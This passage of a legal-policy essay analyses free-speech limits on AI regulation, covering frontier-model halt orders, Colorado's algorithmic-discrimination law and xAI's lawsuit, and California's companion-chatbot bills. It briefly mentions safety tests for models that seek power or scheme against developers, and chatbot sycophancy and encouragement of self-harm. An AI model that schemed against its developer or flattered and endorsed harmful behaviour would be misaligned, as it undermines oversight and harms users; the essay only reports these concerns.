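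Supporters reply that the government would refuse approval because of physical harm, not a model's message, so a model's politics would not affect the decision. Mark and Scher similarly argue that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or scheming against its developer. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. In their view, stopping a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon is closer to regulating conduct than to that kind of censorship.

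I find the reply convincing for a model that could carry out a cyberattack itself, but less convincing for weapons instructions, which do harm only when a person reads and uses them, as the government feared in the *Progressive* case. Mark and Scher also concede that current models act almost entirely by producing text, which makes speech and conduct hard to separate. They cite evidence that safety training can make some political biases worse, so a developer that retrains a model to pass a weapons test might accidentally change the model's political biases. But a side effect that no official wanted is much easier to defend than a rule about politics.

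The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Refusing to approve a hosted model stops a company from selling a service, while refusing to approve open weights stops someone, possibly a university researcher with no service to sell, from publishing a file. Courts have not settled whether weights are speech, but if they decide that they are, requiring approval to post them would literally be a licensing scheme for publication.

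The safety argument for acting before release is strongest for open weights, where the First Amendment objection is also strongest. The government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. An order under section 8 would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded the model a week earlier. The government can, however, halt a hosted model on the day it finds a danger, which makes it harder to show that every hosted model needs approval in advance.

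A notice period might be a reasonable compromise. A developer would notify the government 30 days before posting a frontier model's weights and give it access to test the model. If the government found a catastrophic risk, it would have until the end of the 30 days to persuade a judge to block the release. Otherwise the developer could publish without permission. A challenger could still call the delay a prior restraint, but officials could not block a release by failing to act.

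Such a deadline protects the public only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another framework, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a review requirement will be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. If the center can't keep up, dangerous models will be cleared for release when the deadline passes. Hiring more testers is safer than letting the agency extend its own deadline, which would recreate the delay that the Court condemned in *Freedman*. The institute counts only about five frontier labs, so the number of tests should be manageable.

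### A halt order from March to July

Suppose that government tests in February 2027 suggest that a hosted chatbot can supply missing steps for making a nerve agent. On Monday, March 1, the Commerce Secretary orders the developer to take the chatbot offline. The developer thinks the tests are wrong. It also suspects that the Secretary's real motive is anger at the chatbot's answers about a recent military operation.

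The table shows what happens to the order under three imagined laws. The first gives the Secretary power to halt a dangerous model, without safeguards. The second is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, assuming that the Secretary acts without advance notice and the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day. The third is an invented statute with *Freedman* safeguards, which gives the Secretary three days to go to court. A judge then has 14 days to decide whether the order may continue temporarily and 60 days to reach a final judgment.

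| Date in 2027 | No safeguards | FRONTIER Act, July version | *Freedman* safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Chatbot goes offline | Chatbot goes offline | Chatbot goes offline |
| March 4 | No change | Congress receives the order | Secretary must file in court, or the order ends |
| March 11 | No change | Developer asks for a hearing | Both sides prepare evidence |
| March 18 | No change | Department considers the request | Judge decides whether the order may continue |
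| April 10 | No change | Secretary must rule on the hearing | Court case continues |
| April 14 | No change | Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can sue | Court case continues |
| May 3 | No change | Court has a schedule but no deadline to decide | Judge must give a final judgment |
| July 13 | Order remains until the Secretary changes it | Order ends unless the Secretary renews it | Result depends on the judgment |

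Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer waits 44 days before it can bring an ordinary lawsuit. The Pentagon Papers dispute took 15 days from the first restraint to the Supreme Court's decision. When it does sue, the developer has to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, whereas in *Freedman* the Court put the burden on the government. Suing doesn't suspend the order, and a developer that disobeys could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

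The government could fairly reply by citing a 1990 case about licenses for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas. Three justices thought the city did not have to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof in court, partly because an applicant with a business at stake has a strong reason to sue. A frontier developer has an even stronger reason, and plenty of lawyers to bring the case. But the same justices still wanted applicants to have prompt access to a court, which the FRONTIER Act delays until the department has finished.

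The bill's exception for constitutional claims may not cover the developer in the example. It allows an immediate lawsuit over a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution, but the developer's complaint is that this particular order punishes its chatbot's opinions. A judge might read the exception broadly, since the Supreme Court requires Congress to be very clear when it closes the courts to constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or any order under it".

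The *Freedman* version does not put a dangerous chatbot back online any sooner. If the tests are sound, the Secretary can show them to the judge in private, and the order stays in force. If the Secretary only objects to the chatbot's politics, the order should end by March 18. The safeguards do create a safety risk, because a judge with two weeks to study nerve-agent chemistry may rule wrongly. A court-appointed technical expert would reduce that risk.

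### Adding the missing speech clause

Deadlines limit how long an improper order can last, but they don't tell the Secretary which reasons are improper. A drafter could add a clause such as this:

> The Secretary shall not issue or renew an order, or refuse approval, because of the viewpoint a model expresses or because its answers may offend or persuade the public. If a developer offers evidence that the Secretary did so, the Secretary must prove that the decision would have been the same had the model expressed the opposite view.

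Although the First Amendment already forbids viewpoint discrimination, the clause would let the developer challenge an order as a violation of the statute, which a court can correct without a constitutional ruling. It would also shift the burden of proof to the officials who write the order. They would know that they might have to show, with test results, that they would have issued the same order for a model with different politics.

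The clause would encourage some developers to allege political bias in every case. This would take up government time and add legal fees, but it would not put a dangerous model back on the market, because the order stays in force while the court considers the claim.

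## Keeping algorithmic discrimination out: the Colorado comparison

Colorado regulated algorithmic discrimination, the main harm that the frontier laws leave out even though the Constitution allows states to address it. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies to take care that their AI systems did not discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. President Trump criticized the law in an executive order, xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Supporters of narrow frontier bills can cite this history as evidence that leaving discrimination out was wise, but Colorado's law also cost more to comply with than SB 53, covered far more businesses and had less support from its own state's leaders.

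### How SB 24-205 worked

The main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which the legislature defined by use, not size. As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) treated a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This definition would have covered a small program that ranked rental applicants but not even the largest model if people used it only to write poems.

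Algorithmic discrimination meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. Differential treatment means treating someone worse because of the trait. Differential impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, requires no intent. Suppose a résumé screener passes 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is half the men's, and federal guidelines have treated a rate below four-fifths as a warning sign since 1978. The employer can still defend the screener by showing that it measures something the job requires.

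The developer of a high-risk system and the deployer, the business that used it, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documents on the system's training data, its limitations and how they had tested it for bias. Developers also had to post a public summary and notify the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably discriminated.

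Deployers had more duties, including a risk-management program and an **impact assessment**, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. They had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. A person who received an unfavorable decision could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of the paperwork if they met certain conditions. Only the Attorney General could sue, and the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the act's other requirements.

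An exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination later caused much of the trouble. It excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A hospital could therefore have used AI to advertise nursing jobs to men. The exemption covered expanding the pool and did not mention choosing from it.

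### The charge of false results

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the order's warning that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Secretary to identify burdensome state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that compel unconstitutional disclosures. The last category has nothing to do with bias and might include parts of the frontier laws.

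The charge is most plausible for predictions. Suppose 8% of borrowers in one group default and 5% in another. An accurate model will give the first group worse scores on average. If the lender fears a lawsuit over the resulting gap in approvals, it may ask the developer to lower the predicted risk for the first group, which will make the predictions wrong.

But SB 24-205 did not require equal results. It covered only "unlawful" impact, and civil-rights law generally lets a business defend an accurate test that serves a legitimate need if no less discriminatory test would work as well. A cautious company might still adjust its scores because it could not be sure what the Attorney General would accept, so the order described a possible side effect of the law.

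Altering a program's outputs to correct a bias can also make them more accurate. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that a widely used program for choosing patients who needed extra care predicted their medical costs instead of their illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

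Many outputs in this field are not statements of fact. "This applicant has an 8% chance of default" can be true or false, but "reject this applicant" is a decision. A drafter who wants to avoid the charge can regulate how a business uses a prediction rather than the prediction itself.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, in federal court on April 9, 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sorts the company's claims into four groups: that the law violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

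The free-speech claim relies on the argument that training a model is a kind of editing. xAI says it also expresses its values in Grok's standing instructions, one of which is not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well supported. It says it would have had to revise its editorial choices to suit Colorado's views on fairness in order to reduce the risk of discrimination. The complaint cites a technique from the research literature in which developers balance training data by adding "she worked as an engineer" wherever the data contains "he worked as an engineer".

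This is probably xAI's best point, because companies sell the same general-purpose model for conversation and for hiring. A change made for employers could also affect what Grok tells a student about engineers. But a developer would not always have to retrain the whole model. It could adjust only the version it sells to recruiters, or tell recruiters not to use the model to rank people.

The developer's duty of care also covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's terms for ordinary users already banned high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing, but its business terms did not. xAI could have avoided much of its duty by adding the same ban to its business terms, though it would have lost customers who wanted Grok for those decisions.

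xAI also argues that the law was content-based, since it applied to outputs about job applicants but not to outputs about protein folding. In the company's view, the diversity exemption made the law viewpoint-based as well, because Colorado excused the kind of discrimination it approved of. The complaint first describes the exemption as covering discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and mentions the limit to expanding a pool only later. That limit matters, because inviting more people to apply does not by itself reject anyone.

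The exemption was still a drafting mistake. The word "unlawful" in the main definition already excluded lawful outreach programs, so the exemption could only affect unlawful ones, where it excused discrimination for one purpose and not for others. Colorado gained little from the exemption and gave its opponents their most quotable argument.

xAI also argues that the First Amendment gives Grok's users a right to receive its unaltered answers and bars the state from compelling developers to publish and report how they manage bias. Neither argument depends on the exemption. The second resembles xAI's objection to California's training-data law.

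### The Justice Department's intervention

The Justice Department asked to join the suit on April 24, 2026, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. It relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Act lets the United States join any equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as being of general importance. Federal authorities had never before joined a suit against a state AI law, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden.

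A Justice Department press release (2026) quoted Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon as saying that states may not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". Like the opening of xAI's complaint, the release did not mention that the exemption covers only expanding a pool.

The department's legal claim was narrower than its language. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to classify people by race or sex, not on the First Amendment. Its complaint argued that the state would be pressing businesses into what the department called "demographic-conscious use of AI", because they would have to monitor results by group and adjust their systems whenever a disparity appeared.

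*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city under federal employment law because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit over the exam. The Court left the constitutional question open, but it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. Much of SB 24-205 concerned checks of that kind, although its yearly reviews of systems already in use were closer to what New Haven had done.

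The intervention shows that Colorado could have solved the free-speech problem by deleting every duty to publish and still faced the equal-protection claim. SB 53 does not refer to race, sex or any other protected trait, so neither a company nor the department could easily make that claim against it. Without such a claim, the department would also have no automatic right to join a suit.

### The federal government's own content rule

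In July 2025, five months before the order that criticized Colorado, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids developers to slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Contracts must let the government charge a vendor the cost of removing a model if the vendor breaks these terms.

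This is a rule about content, because an official applying it has to judge a model's opinions as well as its abilities. The order gives only one side's beliefs as an example of dogma, so a court would have reason to call the rule viewpoint-based if it applied to everyone.

Trump's order applies only to federal purchases. An agency that wants a neutral research assistant can specify one, just as it can decide the content of a pamphlet it commissions. Trump also distinguished buying from regulating in the order, which says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt or similar documents.

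The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make health groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money to fight AIDS, because the condition governed what the groups said outside the funded program. The July order is therefore easiest to defend when it applies to the version of a model an agency buys. A company would have a much stronger case if officials refused to buy from it because of its public chatbot's output. Many developers sell nearly the same model to everyone, so the distinction between the two versions may be hard to maintain.

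The order also weakens the claim that the federal government objects to any official pressure on models. Colorado and the federal government both said they wanted fair and accurate AI, but they disagreed about what fairness meant. A frontier law that leaves fairness out has no definition of it for them to dispute.

### The case for Colorado's law

Colorado's best defense is that it was regulating decisions that civil-rights law has covered for decades. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race is still liable if he does it by letter. In 2006 the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. Similarly, a score recommending that a bank refuse a loan looks more like part of the refusal than like speech in its own right.

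xAI's own complaint helps with this defense. To show that Colorado had milder options, xAI lists the federal civil-rights, housing and credit statutes and Colorado's own anti-discrimination act, which already apply to the same decisions. It describes them as laws against intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court has read the federal employment statute since 1971, and the housing statute since 2015, to cover disparate impact as well. Colorado therefore applied an old and disputed idea to new software. The dispute is also wider than AI, since Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

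The act also largely did not regulate a chatbot's opinions. If Grok told a user that affirmative action was unjust, nobody would have gained or lost a job because of the answer, so the duty to prevent discrimination would not have applied. The act did require nearly all AI systems that talk to consumers to disclose that they were AI, but that disclosure is a plain fact about the product.

This defense is weaker for written material about a particular person. A "substantial factor" included any content about a consumer that somebody used as a basis for a consequential decision. xAI gives the example of a judge who uses AI to list clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet. That example seems harmless, but a model might also summarize applicants' essays and describe women as "supportive" and men as "decisive". To prevent this, a developer would have to change how its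 model describes people. The employer's decision is conduct, but a duty on the developer is harder to separate from the text its model writes.

The drafters tried to protect speech expressly, without much success. One clause stated that nothing in the act imposed a duty that adversely affected anyone's freedom of speech, but a company can't tell from such a clause which of the listed duties it may ignore. Another subsection placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed an exemption under the same section, so an official could have argued that a developer relying on the speech clause had to prove that it applied.

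An odder clause excluded question-answering chatbots from the high-risk category if their use policies banned content that was "discriminatory or harmful". The clause had almost no effect, because the exclusion did not apply to a system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a system that was not such a factor was never high-risk anyway. But it did put a content test into a law whose defenders wanted to say it had none. Read alone, the clause offers a legal benefit to developers who prohibit certain speech.

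A better version of Colorado's law would have put the duty of care on deployers, who make the decisions, and required developers of general-purpose models only to explain how they had tested their products and which uses they advised against. It would also have dropped the diversity exemption and defined discrimination as a violation of a named civil-rights statute. These changes would not have satisfied people who oppose disparate-impact liability, but they would have left less speech for a court to consider.

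### Repeal, and what became of the suit

State leaders had doubts about the law long before the federal government attacked it. *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (Forman, Glasser and Shah) reports that Polis signed it nine days after the House passed it and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it. He worried about its effect on the technology industry and objected that it departed from the usual focus on intentional discrimination by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". In August 2025 Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic". Later that month the legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, without changing the duties it imposed.

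A working group that Polis had convened proposed a much narrower law on March 17, 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the repeal, but it may have sped it up. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reports that legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1 and that the Senate passed it on May 7. Polis signed it on May 14. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think he was likely responding to the lawsuit, the federal intervention and pressure from industry. The existing law's approaching start date gave legislators another reason to hurry.

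SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that materially influences a consequential decision. Businesses must tell people when they use such technology. After an unfavorable decision, they have 30 days to explain it and the technology's role, and the person can ask them to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. The bill drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programs, and no longer covers decisions about legal services.

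Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right to human review as new, but the 2024 law already included an appeal to a human where feasible. They also write that the new act avoids any mention of discrimination, which is more accurate for its duties than for its liability rules. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, explains that when somebody sues over discrimination under other state law, the act divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault. A developer is responsible only if the deployer used the product as intended.

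The new duties are easier to defend under the First Amendment because they mostly require a business to state facts about a decision it has made, but they are less useful to victims of bias. A rejected applicant can learn that software contributed to the decision, but not that the software rejected women twice as often as men. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that people cannot use the right of correction to change opinions, predictions or scores. If an applicant's data are accurate but the score is biased, human review is the only remedy the act itself offers, and the reviewer may not know about the bias either.

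Civil-rights advocates had sought something closer to the original law. In 2023 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published a model bill that would have required companies to test systems for discrimination before and after using them. The reasoning is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision and rarely has the data to show a pattern, so someone else must look for one. After the repeal, the privacy organization EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in asking for stronger Attorney General's rules under the new act and a companion law on chatbots. But regulators can't use rules to restore a duty of care that the legislature has removed.

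xAI's lawsuit remains open, and no court has ruled on whether the 2024 law was constitutional. On April 24, the day the Justice Department joined, the parties asked the court to pause the case. StateScoop quotes their motion as saying that Weiser did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the order protects companies from both investigation and penalties over alleged violations during the pause. Because the state had agreed to it, the order is not evidence that the judge doubted the law.

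The pause also covers SB 26-189. Under the order, xAI must request an injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward. The new law could therefore take effect in January before the state can enforce it. As of November 16, 2026, the docket showed no request for an injunction. Most of xAI's complaint challenges duties that no longer exist, so the company would need to raise new objections or drop much of its case.

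### The clauses beside those of SB 53

The table compares both Colorado laws with California's frontier law.

| | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors a protected group | Unfavorable decisions that people cannot understand or contest | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, arising in a listed way |
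| Trigger | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated output materially influences a consequential decision | Training uses more than 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers, with relief for some small deployers | Developers and deployers of any size | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with impact assessments | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Publishing and following a safety framework, and reporting incidents |
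| Contested values | Disparate impact and diversity | How much human review is reasonable | How likely a catastrophe is |

The laws differ most in who sets the standard. A company subject to SB 53 chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it can seldom complain that the state has imposed a view on it. Under SB 24-205, the Attorney General and eventually a judge would have decided whether a company had been careful enough and whether a disparity was unlawful. Judges decide such questions in ordinary discrimination cases, but the answers depend on a political dispute, unlike decisions about how to secure model weights.

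SB 53's computing threshold is also easier to defend, because Colorado's trigger depended on what an output was about and how a business had used it. A rule triggered by use differs from one triggered by a message, but Colorado's trigger gave xAI room to argue that the law was content-based.

### Whether narrow scope spared the frontier laws

Some of the evidence supports the view that Colorado's law failed because it covered discrimination and that SB 53 survived because it did not. The federal order and the Justice Department both objected to the ban on algorithmic discrimination itself. Polis, a Democrat, disliked regulating results without regard to intent. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban in July 2026, two months after the repeal. No business had to obey the law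 by then, so the proposal can't have targeted it because of its costs.

But businesses had other reasons to oppose the law. SB 24-205 applied to banks, hospitals, landlords, schools and employers, many of which had never built an AI system, and it required most of them to repeat impact assessments every year. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations warned that the bill would hold back innovation. SB 53 places its main duties on a few rich companies, one of which, Anthropic, supported the bill.

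Businesses have also kept objecting since the discrimination duties were dropped. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026), the US Chamber complains that companies will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect and that Colorado has not estimated the cost. It wants at least twelve months to comply, or some other grace period. The state has offered only a statement that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The dispute is no longer about bias, which suggests that the 2024 law's cost and breadth would have caused trouble even without the argument over DEI.

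Other laws show that leaving out algorithmic discrimination is neither necessary for an AI law to take effect nor enough to protect it from a veto or a lawsuit. SB 1047 covered only catastrophic harms, and Newsom still vetoed it. California's training-data law does not require anyone to prevent bias, yet xAI sued over it. Illinois amended its civil-rights statute in 2024 to forbid employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The amendment took effect in January 2026, though it covered only employment and did not require yearly impact assessments.

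The inference is stronger for particular legal arguments than for whether a law survives overall. A company challenging SB 53 could not point to a diversity exemption or claim that the state was making it classify people by race. It could still object to compelled disclosures, vague terms and burdens on interstate commerce. It might even borrow the phrase about truthful outputs and argue that a model withholds a truthful answer when it refuses to give an accurate recipe for a nerve agent. Few officials would want to support that argument publicly, and California would reply that SB 53 does not require the refusal.

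If Wiener had added Colorado's discrimination duties to SB 53, he would probably have brought employers, lenders and landlords into the opposition and given the Justice Department an equal-protection claim. Either might have defeated the bill. A shorter section forbidding large developers to mislead customers about their bias tests would have avoided most of these problems and all of the argument over diversity exemptions, but it would have done much less for rejected job applicants.

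## Putting chatbot child-safety rules in separate bills

SB 53 does not cover cases where a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes them. California legislators addressed this danger in 2025 through two other bills, SB 243 and AB 1064. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, two weeks after signing SB 53. Both bills regulate chatbot output much more directly than SB 53 does, so they carry constitutional risks that SB 53 mostly avoids.

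### What SB 243 requires

Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker wrote SB 243. The Assembly passed it 59–1 and the Senate 33–3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. The law has no computing threshold or revenue test, so a two-person startup can have the same duties as OpenAI.

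An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let users talk to its chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Operators must warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis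 referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York had enacted a companion-chatbot law with similar transparency and safety rules earlier in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025).

### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it. (In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that promotes it.) An early version covered companion chatbots as well as AI systems that collect children's biometric data or give children social scores, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). By September, the bill covered only companion chatbots.

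The final bill barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis prepared after the veto, lists six kinds:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering unsupervised mental health therapy, or discouraging the child from seeking help
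- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of these safeguards

The Senate passed the bill 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8. The bill's "not foreseeably capable" standard is very hard to meet, because a persistent user can get a language model to say almost anything. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that companies could comply only by shutting minors out. It also called several items on the list too subjective, and asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real. In its veto request, CCIA (2025) also called the bill's definitions vague and its knowledge standards unreasonable.

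Newsom accepted the coalition's main point. In his veto message, he called the interactions "abhorrent" but warned that the bill might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors", who he said need to learn to use AI safely. He did not mention the First Amendment. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

Bauer-Kahan replied that AB 1064 would still have allowed educational tools, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the bill's defeat on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* also says Newsom largely sided with industry groups that had lobbied hard.

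| | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Wiener | Padilla and Becker | Bauer-Kahan |
| Outcome | Signed September 29, 2025 | Signed October 13, 2025 | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers | Operators of companion chatbots, of any size | Operators of companion chatbots, of any size |
| Harm | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Suicide, self-harm, sexual content for minors, mistaking a machine for a person | Six kinds of harmful behavior toward minors |
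| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Give notices and maintain a self-harm protocol | Keep chatbots capable of that behavior away from minors |
| Who can sue | Attorney General, and whistleblowers over retaliation | Anyone injured | State and private plaintiffs |

### Rules that depend on what the chatbot says

Under SB 53, a model's answer about a nerve agent matters because it shows the model could help cause deaths. The chatbot bills treat some answers as harmful in themselves, so a court usually has to read the conversation to decide whether a company broke the law.

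Suppose two chatbots have the same information about suicide, but one urges a teenager to live and the other urges her to die. A test of dangerous capabilities might score them equally. AB 1064 would have restricted only the second, for an excellent reason, but it would still have distinguished between viewpoints. SB 243 avoids this by referring to suicide and self-harm "content" in general, which covers much more speech, perhaps including a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet* or of California's law on assisted dying. The protocol it requires also applies to conversations with adults, so the state can't defend all of it as child protection. However, operators write their own protocols, much as developers write their own frameworks under SB 53.

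Even a ban on encouraging suicide is not clearly constitutional. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but it suggests that a rule against giving a suicidal user practical help is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a rule against encouragement.

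AB 1064's clause on **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, raised a different problem. A rule against putting a child's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy" requires somebody to decide which beliefs are accurate. The clause would have been a small misinformation law, applying to a teenager's views on religion or vaccines as well as dieting. Sycophancy does cause real harm, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did.

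Rules on what a chatbot says about itself are mostly easier to defend, because a disclosure such as "You are talking to a machine" states a fact about a product. A draft of California's 2026 bill also required operators to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it was sentient or conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious, so that rule came closer to taking a side on a disputed question, although few companies would want to challenge it in court.

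### What *Brown* and *Paxton* allow

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that fined shops up to $1,000 for selling or renting violent video games to minors. California asked the Court to recognize a new category of speech that states could keep from children. The Court refused because the country had no tradition of restricting children's access to violent stories, and it applied strict scrutiny. The state's studies did not prove that violent games make children aggressive. The law also did not cover other violent entertainment, and it restricted children whose parents did not object to the games. The industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents who did object.

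A company challenging a chatbot law could use most of these points. Novels, films and websites also present self-harm attractively, and the chatbot laws don't cover them. Companies have adopted safeguards voluntarily, and the Assembly committee's staff list several, including Character.AI's ban on users under 18 and parental controls from Meta and OpenAI. California has more direct evidence than it had in *Brown*, because families' complaints quote long exchanges between chatbots and teenagers who later died. But these are mostly allegations that no court has tested.

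The state's best argument is that a chatbot speaks to one child, remembers what the child has said and adapts its reply. In *Brown*, California similarly argued that video games were different because they were interactive, and the Court answered that books had long let readers choose how a story continued. That answer is less convincing for a chatbot, because nobody wrote its replies in advance.

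*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is more helpful to the states. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. States may keep children from sexual material that is obscene for minors even if adults have a right to see it, and the majority thought the age check burdened adults only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny.

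*Paxton* should protect a rule that a chatbot must check a user's age before writing explicit sexual scenes. It gives much less support to limits on flattery, conversations about death or non-explicit romance. *Brown* is still the closer precedent for those limits, though some lower courts may extend *Paxton*. Masnick and Gellis's Techdirt posts (*netchoice*) follow the spread of age checks and parental consent rules to sites without pornography. A June 2026 post attributes a Sixth Circuit ruling in favor of Ohio's social media law to "moral panic".

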